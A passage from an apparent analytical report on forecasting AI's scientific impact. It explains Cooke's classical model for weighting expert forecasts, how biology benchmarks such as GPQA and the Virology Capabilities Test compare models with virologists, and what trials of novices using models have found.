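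For every seed question, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile (another word for percentile). These divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true answer should land in them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the organisers work out the share of true answers that landed in each bin, *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄), and measure how far these shares are from *p*:

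*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The score is then:

Calibration score = 1 − *F*(2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*))

*F* is the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large 2*N* · *I* gets by chance. The calibration score is therefore approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would end up at least this far from the expected shares. Here are two experts, Ana and Ben, after ten seed questions:

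| Where the true answer fell | Expected count | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2*N* · *I* | | 0.89 | 15.7 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.001 |

Ben's 90% ranges missed six times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. Ana's missed twice, which could easily be bad luck. An expert whose ranges never missed, with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, would score 0.55. This is lower than Ana's score because ranges that always contain the answer may be too wide.

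An expert's *information score* is higher when her ranges are narrower. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. They then compare the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval, using a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. The expert's quantiles divide the interval into bins. For each bin, the organisers divide her probability by the bin's share of the interval, take the logarithm, and multiply it by her probability. They then add up the results.

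Take the expert who answered the Phase II question with 30%, 42% and 60%, and suppose the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Her information score on that question is 0.81. A colleague who answered 10%, 42% and 85% would score 0.08. The organisers average these scores over all the seed questions. Anyone can get a high score by naming absurdly narrow ranges, so it counts only in combination with calibration:

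Weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off

Weight = 0, if it does not

The organisers scale the weights to add up to 1, then use them to average the experts' distributions. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does. If Ana's information score is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.6, she still gets about 300 times his weight.

To set the cut-off, the organisers try different values, pool the experts who pass each one, and score the pooled forecasts on the seed questions as if they came from a single expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke also needs a cut-off because the score is not proper without one, even in the long run.

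In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, a common version of the method gave all the weight to one person.

### Tests on held-back questions

Weights chosen on a set of seed questions beat equal weights on those same questions in 32 of the 33 panels, as expected. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and score both methods on the rest.

Eggstaff and colleagues calculated performance weights from some of the questions in each of 62 studies and tested them on the rest, using every possible way of dividing the questions. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of the studies. Colson and Cooke then calculated weights from 80% of the questions in their own 33 panels and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights did better in 26, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally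 good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42.

"Won" here means a higher product of calibration and information. In the 49 panels, performance weights averaged a lower calibration score on the held-back questions than equal weights did (0.43 compared with 0.54), but their narrower ranges offset this in the product.

That trade-off is somewhat suspect, because short tests penalise overconfidence only lightly. With ten seed questions, the 20% held back is only two questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. On five questions, her calibration score averaged 0.23, compared with 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated expert. If her information score were twice as high as the other expert's, their combined scores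 would be nearly equal.

A test that ignores the width of the ranges would be more convincing, but such tests have given mixed results. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of held-back predictions. They made 75 million predictions by reusing the same 62 studies, so the result is less certain than it would be with that many independent predictions. Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) mentions an earlier comparison that found no significant difference.

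Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the method works on questions other than the seed questions used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke replied that removing single questions is biased against his method. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast for heads is 50%. If Clemen's procedure removes one tail, there are more heads than tails left, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight and the pooled forecast rises to 68%. The procedure then tests that forecast on the removed tail.

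This is a good reply, and Cooke supported it by splitting the seed questions in each of 13 studies into two halves and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Clemen also asked whether experts have an incentive to answer each question honestly. The model is weaker on this point because it scores a whole set of answers together. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best policy only in the long run, which requires more than ten seed questions.

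Cooke defends this design with two imaginary weather forecasters who each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, with probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is not, because it always rains when she gives a chance above 50% and never rains when she gives a chance below 50%. The second forecaster does better on a standard quadratic score, similar to the Brier score. Cooke considers this a defect in the score because her probabilities are wildly inaccurate, but most people deciding whether to take an umbrella would find her forecasts more useful.

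The benefit of weighting experts by performance depends mostly on whether the panel includes at least one very well calibrated expert. In a study of surgery for obstetric fistula, all eight experts scored poorly, and weights based on one or two seed questions beat equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials. In another panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights on held-back questions.

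Cooke invented the method and co-wrote several of these tests, so work by other groups is especially useful. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that weighting can improve a panel's judgements but is not guaranteed to.

### Track records and predictions of other people's answers

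Forecasting tournaments provide much longer records than ten seed questions. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by ranking thousands of people on more than 100 questions over about nine months (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Colson and Cooke point out that keeping only the top 2% amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero.

Organisers who weight people by past accuracy usually adjust for difficulty, since anyone can get a low Brier score by choosing easy questions. For each question, they subtract the group's average score from the forecaster's and divide by the group's standard deviation. A forecaster who scores 0.30 on a question where the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10 gets an adjusted score of −1, which is one standard deviation better than average.

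Weighting experts by track record makes sense only if skill lasts. Cooke and colleagues tested this in their 49 panels by creating imaginary experts, whose answer to each question came from a randomly chosen member of the same panel. They reshuffled each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between real experts were only noise, two or three of the 49 panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

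The differences between experts are clearly more than luck on individual questions. But all the answers came from a single elicitation, so this test can't distinguish a lasting trait from a temporary condition, such as being tired that afternoon. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the same people would do well a year later or on another subject.

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the possible signs of skill into five groups, in rough order of how closely they relate to accuracy. Past accuracy comes first and agreement with other forecasters second. Next come behaviour, such as frequent updating, and then intelligence and thinking style. Expertise, which includes knowledge tests and professional record, comes last. Hemming and colleagues similarly say that age, experience and reputation among peers rarely identify the person who will beat the group.

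This favours weighting forecasters by their track records rather than their credentials for questions that resolve within months. Track records are less helpful for weighting forecasts about 2040, because XPT participants who were more accurate on short-run questions did not hold clearly different views about long-run risks from those who were less accurate.

When outcomes are decades away, organisers can score forecasts against other people's answers. The simplest method, *proxy scoring*, measures how far each forecast is from the group's consensus. This works if the consensus is good and individual errors are mostly random. If the same press releases have misled the whole panel, proxy scoring gives the most weight to the forecasters closest to the mistaken consensus.

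In other methods, each person gives both an estimate and a prediction of the panel's average estimate. Suppose the average estimate is 28%, but the average prediction was 24%. People tend to base their predictions on what they think everyone knows, while their estimates also include what only they know. The gap of 4 percentage points therefore suggests that private information raised the estimates. *Minimal pivoting* adds this gap to the average estimate, giving 32%.

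This method addresses the same problem as extremising, but it measures how much information forecasters share instead of guessing. It would be easy to add to a survey about AI in science, where a biologist may have unpublished results that people who follow AI benchmarks haven't heard of. However, it requires forecasters to have a decent idea of what the rest of the panel thinks, which may be unrealistic when the panel mixes economists with virologists.

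### Seed questions for AI in science

Hemming and colleagues give several criteria for seed questions. They should draw on the knowledge that the main question needs and have the same format. They should be neither easy to guess nor impossible, and they should preferably concern the future. At least two people who know the field should review them. For the question about AI-discovered drugs in Phase II trials, the seeds might include:

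- How many new drugs will the US Food and Drug Administration approve in the next 12 months?
- What percentage of the Phase II cancer trials due to finish by June will have reported results by December?
- What percentage of the drug candidates that AI companies list on their websites today will be gone in a year?
- A laboratory is about to test 40 AI-designed proteins. How many will bind to their targets?

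All of them resolve within about a year, and someone who understands why drug projects fail should have an advantage.

Scores on AI benchmarks are much more convenient because there are plenty of them and forecasts can be checked within weeks or months, without laboratory work. But predicting them mostly requires knowing how fast models improve and when companies will release the next ones. An AI engineer could do this very well without knowing how often promising molecules turn out to damage the liver.

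Benchmark results also tend to move together, but the calibration formula treats them as independent. Suppose a pharmacologist answers ten benchmark questions, and a surprisingly good model then beats all ten of her medians. Eight of the scores fall within her 90% ranges and two land above them, so her bin counts are 0, 0, 8 and 2, which give a calibration score of about 0.002. The formula counts her one mistake, underestimating this model, ten times. An engineer with Ana's score of 0.83 and equally wide ranges would get about 400 times the pharmacologist's weight on the Phase II question, even though the pharmacologist is probably the better judge of it.

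The usual checks would not reveal this, because the weighted panel would also do very well on held-back benchmark questions, which test the same knowledge. Organisers can avoid the problem by calculating separate weights for each kind of question, so that benchmark seeds affect only benchmark forecasts, and by choosing seeds that don't all depend on the same event.

Classical-model studies also need enough seed questions. Most use 10 to 15. In Cooke's simulations, a severely overconfident expert got a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. Cooke's rule of thumb is that about 20 questions are enough to tell severe overconfidence from good calibration. Even 50 are not enough to detect a more mildly overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

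Five seed questions are therefore too few to justify unequal weights, and ten are a bare minimum. A panel as large as LEAP's would need more, because among hundreds of people a few overconfident ones will get top scores by luck, and the cut-off tends to favour the top scorers.

Experts' weights can be unstable even in a well-designed study. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets who answered 16 seed questions. When the researchers calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

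## How benchmarks compare models with human experts

Like seed questions, benchmarks have known answers. Their builders test a model and a group of experts, then compare the two scores. The results vary a lot from test to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model scored 56% on a virology test where virologists had averaged 22%, but only 41% on a test of fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, where a strong biologist gets about 54%. Such gaps depend partly on the model and partly on how the builders chose, equipped and scored the experts.

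### Building an expert baseline

Experts are easier to beat when the bar for counting as one is lower. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That suits a claim about "human-level" AI, but most of those adults would have to guess on a virology question. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement about experiments, sets a much higher bar. Its 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

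Experts also do better on questions from their own specialism. A virologist who studies one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another, whereas a model's training data probably covers both. Giving every expert the whole test therefore favours the model. Matching questions to specialisms favours the experts instead, but each expert then answers fewer questions, so individual scores are noisier.

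*TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4–16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before they started, which should have raised their scores. A strict time limit probably favours an AI system, which reads and writes much faster than a person. An expert on a flat fee has little reason to spend an hour on one hard question, and careless expert answers make the model look better.

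Tools usually help people, but they can also change what a test measures. The experts in *TasteVal* all used the same AI model, Opus 4.8, to write their code, but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A slow programmer with good ideas could therefore still do well, so the comparison mostly measured judgement.

Finally, benchmark builders have to turn many people's scores into one baseline. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so a model that matches this baseline is better than a typical expert. This doesn't hold if the model also keeps the better of two attempts.

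OpenAI mostly uses the 80th percentile of its experts. These are its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Experts | Human figure for comparison | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virologists | 31% (roughly the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
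| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | A pooled group | 80% (the experts' most common answer to each question) | 63.3% | 90.0% |

With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on one or two individuals' scores. The last test is stricter because it compares Astra with the group's most common answer, which is usually better than a typical member's. Astra declined to answer many of that test's questions, and OpenAI counts every refusal as a success to get an upper limit on what the model could do. Whether Astra beats the experts therefore depends on how refusals are counted.

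### GPQA and the value of specialist training

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which were meant to be too hard for a clever person to answer by searching the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would give a score of 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

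GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. That put it slightly ahead of skilled people with a search engine and far behind specialists.

Some accounts give the experts' score as 74% instead of 65%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the higher figure as their score after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. LabIndex, an aggregator of benchmark results, says the adjustment discounted the experts' clear mistakes. Dropping flawed questions makes a test fairer, but discounting mistakes only for the experts favors them over the model.

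Most recent scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way raises those experts' score. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the two checkers would score 100% on the selected questions, but a new expert would still average only 65%. LabIndex reports expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If the selection rule had been applied strictly, the checkers would have scored 100%, so the rule was probably looser in practice or the figure includes other people's answers.

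Uncertainty about the baseline hardly affects today's comparison. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* rankings of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show much further improvement.

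### The Virology Capabilities Test

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the non-profit SecureBio, describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is designed to test the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Of these, 68 contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. After the review and removals, 322 questions remained.

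*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports a human baseline of 22.1%, the average score of 36 virologists who had internet access and answered questions on the methods they had named as their strongest. OpenAI's o3, the best model when SecureBio published the test in 2025, scored 43.8% on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone compared models with virologists on this test.

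Scores have continued to rise. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists about 54% for the successor model, and Astra followed with 55.8% in September.

Virologists get fewer than a quarter of the questions right in their own specialism, and the scoring probably explains much of this. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets the whole question right 0.78⁶ = 23% of the time. A model that judges 87% of the statements correctly gets 0.87⁶ = 43%. These figures are close to the real scores for the virologists and o3. A model can therefore nearly double the experts' score while being only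 9 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

The question format also affects the comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI first tested o3 on an easier version of the test with a single correct option. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The virologists scored 22.1% on the harder version, so comparing their score with o3's 59% would give o3 a lead of 37 points instead of 22.

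### What "outperforms 94% of virologists" measures

SecureBio reported that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists, based on comparing each virologist's score with the model's score on the same questions. This is better than comparing o3's average on the full test with each person's average on a subset, since some subsets are harder than others. If the percentage covers all 36 people in the baseline, o3 beat 34 of them.

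The 94% figure means that o3 beat 34 of the 36 virologists, not that it would beat 94% of the world's virologists. Even if the 36 had been a random sample, 34 wins would be compatible with a true share of about 82% to 98%. The figure also doesn't measure how many questions o3 answered correctly or by how much it beat any particular virologist.

Some individual scores also rest on very few questions. On World Class Bio, another of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one who had answered only two questions. An expert with a 22% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right about 5% of the time, and so finish ahead of every model.

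Beating individuals is also much easier than beating a team. If three virologists vote on each statement, each is right 78% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 88% of the time. The team would then score about 45% on questions with six statements, slightly above o3's score. A team of five would score about 63%, above Astra's. Real colleagues have often learned the same wrong things, so voting would help them less than this, though a good discussion might help them more. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists, which is a much stronger claim than the one about 94% of individuals.

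Models can also be compared with the best expert in a baseline. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist in the VCT baseline. SecureBio had seen only one earlier model do this, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the baseline included only 36 people, and a larger group would probably have had a higher top score.

### The normalised score

In a 2025 study, Justen tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. A lead of 10 points means something different on a test where experts get 20% than on one where they get 85%, so he put the results on a common scale:

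Normalised score = (model − expert) / (1 − expert)

A model that matches the experts gets 0, and one with a perfect score gets 1. The number in between is the share of the distance from the experts' score to a perfect score that the model has covered. Justen used only the text questions from the VCT, where o3 did about twice as well as the experts. On the full test, its normalised score is:

(0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) = 0.217 / 0.779 = 0.28

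Astra's score of 55.8% covers 0.43 of the distance between the experts' score and a perfect score. o3 covered little more than a quarter of that distance, which might surprise a forecaster who had read only that it "doubled" the experts' score.

Ratios and normalised scores can rank a model's lead on different benchmarks differently. Astra's VCT score is 2.5 times the experts' average, whereas the top score on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2 times the 81.3% given for experts. But the normalised scores are 0.43 for the VCT and 0.76 for GPQA Diamond. Ratios can be large when experts score badly, whereas even a small lead can give a high normalised score when experts score well, because little room for improvement remains.

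The scale also penalises models below the baseline more heavily when the experts score higher. A model 10 points behind gets −0.13 if the experts score 22.1%, and −1 if they score 90%. An average of normalised scores over several benchmarks can therefore depend mostly on one easy test. To score a perfect 1, a model must match the answer key even where the key is wrong.

### Objections to the comparisons

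One complaint is that benchmark builders choose questions because a person or model got them wrong, which is a good reason to distrust some trends in scores. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the builders keep only the 500 or so that it gets wrong. Its official score is zero, but it would get about half of them right on a second attempt without having improved. The next model would therefore appear to be much better even if it were only equally capable.

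Question filtering does much less to explain a model's lead over experts than its lead over non-experts. GPQA and the VCT removed questions that non-experts could answer, which hurts non-experts and if anything should help specialists. Removing questions that current models can answer would make it harder for a model to beat people. But filtering also limits what the score represents. The VCT concentrates on problems that a web search won't solve, while a working virologist presumably also spends plenty of time on problems that a search would solve.

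Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading software that rejects a correct answer because of its format. It uses statistics to find suspicious questions for an expert to review, such as those that models tend to get right when they do badly on the rest of the test. In two school-level benchmarks that other researchers had already cleaned up, the expert found 16 more invalid questions.

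LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 of the 198, but the top model's score is equivalent to missing only nine. Either the estimate is too high or the model gives the answer in the key to some invalid questions, by luck or because it has seen them before. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models disagree with the key and flagged only six of the 165 it analysed. On those six, the models seemed to have chosen a convincing wrong option, so the key was probably correct.

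The best remedy is to have specialists check the disputed answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed problems from their own subfields and decided whether the error lay in the benchmark, the grader or the model. On two of the benchmarks, they repaired faulty questions where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition. The paper concludes that leading physics benchmarks are nearly saturated once such errors are corrected. However, if reviewers look only at answers marked wrong, their corrections will almost always raise the model's score. A fair comparison with people would need the same review of the people's wrong answers.

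Models may also have seen the questions, or discussions of them, during training. Private tests can address this problem. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, and Astra still beat the experts' 80th percentile by 12 points. Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to explain all of the models' lead in biology. Models may well have read papers about similar methods, as the experts have.

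A small expert baseline makes percentiles less reliable than averages. OpenAI reports that the 78th-percentile score among the VCT virologists was 30.8%. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and an average over 36 people is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. That uncertainty is too small to explain o3's lead of almost 22 points, but it would matter a great deal if a model led by only 3. A larger sample would not help if the organisers had recruited the wrong people.

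The last objection is that experts took these tests without the models they can now use. For the VCT this was realistic at the time. All the virologists SecureBio asked said they didn't use language models in their work, although almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that matched their performance. But a baseline from 2025 describes working scientists less well as they adopt AI. The unaided score is still useful for judging what a model can do alone. A comparison of experts with and without a model would be better for estimating how much faster virology will go, but the VCT baseline doesn't include experts using models. Adding a person to a model doesn't always help, since novices using models scored 28%, well below what the best models now score alone.

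### Standards for human baselines

In 2025, Wei and colleagues recommended standards for human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites their work when describing a common fault in AI companies' reports. A company may claim that its model is "above human average" without explaining how expert the humans were.

Under STREAM, a company that uses a human baseline should describe who the participants were, how it recruited them and how it got them to perform at their best. It should also report their scores and any differences between their test and the model's. A company without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. These rules cover only reporting, so a company can follow them all and still publish a bad test.

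Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When they added published expert scores to the report's chart of six tests, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the other three. They acknowledged that their improved chart was also flawed, because the experts had taken the harder version of the VCT. None of the three reports stated what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

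The newer *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* goes beyond reporting test conditions and proposes giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. That would rule out the mismatch on the VCT. Identical conditions can still be unfair, because a time limit that is generous for a model may be far too short for a person.

### What a lead over experts establishes

A lead on the VCT shows that a model can read a description of a failed experiment and pick out the correct statements more often than a virologist working alone. A statement counts as correct if a few other virologists agreed that it was. SecureBio therefore suspects that the models are drawing on the wisdom of crowds, because they have learned from the writings of far more specialists than anyone could consult. This would be useful in a laboratory, where a student with a failed experiment often has to ask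 several colleagues before one recognises the problem.

In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a virologist has already noticed the problem and decided which details matter before the model sees the question. Most questions also list possible answers. A model might also be good at noticing problems, selecting the relevant details, repeating an experiment to see whether the advice works, deciding whether another project would be better, or continuing a project for six months, but the VCT doesn't test these abilities.

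An answer key written by experts also makes it hard to tell whether a model is better than the experts' consensus. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right in those cases, their answers are still marked wrong. Epoch AI suggests using problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer can check, as in its collection of open mathematics problems. Such a test has no expert baseline, but each solution is a new result that mathematicians can examine. Virology troubleshooting is harder to test this way because someone has to try the answer in a laboratory.

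## What trials of novices using models have found

A novice using a model may ask the wrong questions, miss errors in the answers or act on them badly, and a score from testing the model alone doesn't reflect these difficulties. Uplift trials account for them by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then setting both groups the same tasks.

### The full comparison

A complete trial would have five groups: novices with and without models, experts with and without models, and models on their own. Researchers could answer a different question by comparing each pair of groups.

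| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Novices with models and novices without | How much novices gain from models |
| Experts with models and experts without | How much experts gain from models |
| Novices with models and experts without | How far a model can replace training |
| Experts with models and novices with models | How much training still helps when everyone has a model |
| Novices with models and standalone models | Whether users improve on the models' own answers or spoil them |

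Experts do most scientific research, so how much models help them matters most for forecasts of scientific progress. Few studies measure this. A typical benchmark paper compares unaided experts with standalone models. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without models, unaided experts, and standalone models, but not experts with models. Active Site's laboratory trial included only novices.

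On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), unaided virologists averaged 22% and o3 scored 44%, but these results don't determine how well a virologist using o3 would do. She might score 22% if she ignored it, 44% if she copied its answers, and more than 44% if she could tell when it was wrong.

When novices with models beat experts without them, the two groups differ in both training and access to a model. The result suggests that a model can replace some training on those tasks, but training could still be just as valuable once experts use models too. If virologists with models scored 50% on the VCT, for example, they would lead assisted novices by 22 percentage points, more than the 17-point lead unaided virologists have over unaided novices.

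### Novices on computer-based tests

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. Ten people, most of them with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, which largely cancels out differences in ability. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on two sets of long coding tasks, typically one task per person, and the organisers assigned conditions at random.

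Participants with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

The label "novice" was loose, because the organisers relied on participants' descriptions of their own backgrounds. One person in the internet-only condition mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. Some participants also had experience testing language models and writing prompts, which probably made them better at using models than most beginners.

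These are the main scores that Zhang and colleagues state:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no models | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
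| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench (coding), best result of three tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology (a multi-part design task) | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with access to models did clearly better on most of these tests. On the VCT, they answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly, while unaided novices answered almost none.

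### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

In the headline result, the odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without. This was reported as "4.16× more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure in nearly the same words. But the figure applies to the odds of a right answer, not the probability.

Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives:

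0.219 / (1 + 0.219) = 18%

Zhang and colleagues report an assisted accuracy of "over 17%", about 3.6 times the unassisted accuracy. If accuracy had really risen 4.16 times, it would have reached 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an assisted accuracy between 12% and 27%.

The difference between odds and probabilities grows as tasks get easier. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised them to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. A forecaster who multiplied 50% by 4.16 would get an impossible 208%.

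### How fair the comparison with experts was

Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio, claims that a model can sometimes approximate years of biology study within hours. The comparison with experts supports this only weakly. Experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the three capabilities tests in the table.

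The extra time probably helped the novices with models, whose scores rose as they worked on most benchmarks. The scores of novices without models barely moved, so time alone was not enough. Participants recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, which would allow a fairer comparison between the novices' guesses after half an hour and the experts' final answers. (The virologists did have one advantage on the VCT, since they answered questions on the methods they knew best.)

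The novices' leads over experts are also small for the amount of data. The study used 60 VCT questions, with two participants for each. Even with 120 answers from assisted novices, chance could move a score of 28% by about 8 points in either direction, which is more than their 5.5-point lead over the virologists. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, their lead was about 10 points, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 11.

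Experts outscored novices with models by 7 points on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques, troubleshooting and calculations. That lead is no more certain than the novices' leads on other tests. The results suggest that novices with models did about as well as hurried experts without them. This would still be remarkable for people with degrees in English and film, but it is a weaker claim than "novices beat experts".

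### The task where models did not help

On Long-Form Virology, novices without models scored slightly higher than novices with them, though the difference could easily be due to chance. All participants had received the main published paper on the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models could help less because the task then required reading rather than searching for information.

If that is right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the relevant information. Someone who already has a good textbook or a helpful supervisor would gain less than the other benchmarks suggest. But only about 15 people attempted the task, so the evidence is weak. Neither group scored at all on one of the ABC-Bench coding tasks, so that task can't show whether models help.

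### Where standalone models did better

Models working alone often scored higher than novices who could consult them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 49%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, they led by 18 points.

Among participants assisted by models, 81% asked a model directly for an answer at least once, 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps someone who can recognise a mistake, but a novice may replace a right answer with a wrong one when checking.

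Part of the gap may come from comparing novices with the best model, which researchers can pick after marking the answers. Novices have to choose between models without knowing which is right. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the figure given is the models' average score rather than the best model's, assisted novices matched it almost exactly.

The result was reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best standalone model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 of these questions, and 27.8% corresponds to five right answers. With four, the novices would have been about level with the best model. Some participants also found exam questions posted in full online, which led the organisers to stop collecting data early.

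### Novices in the laboratory

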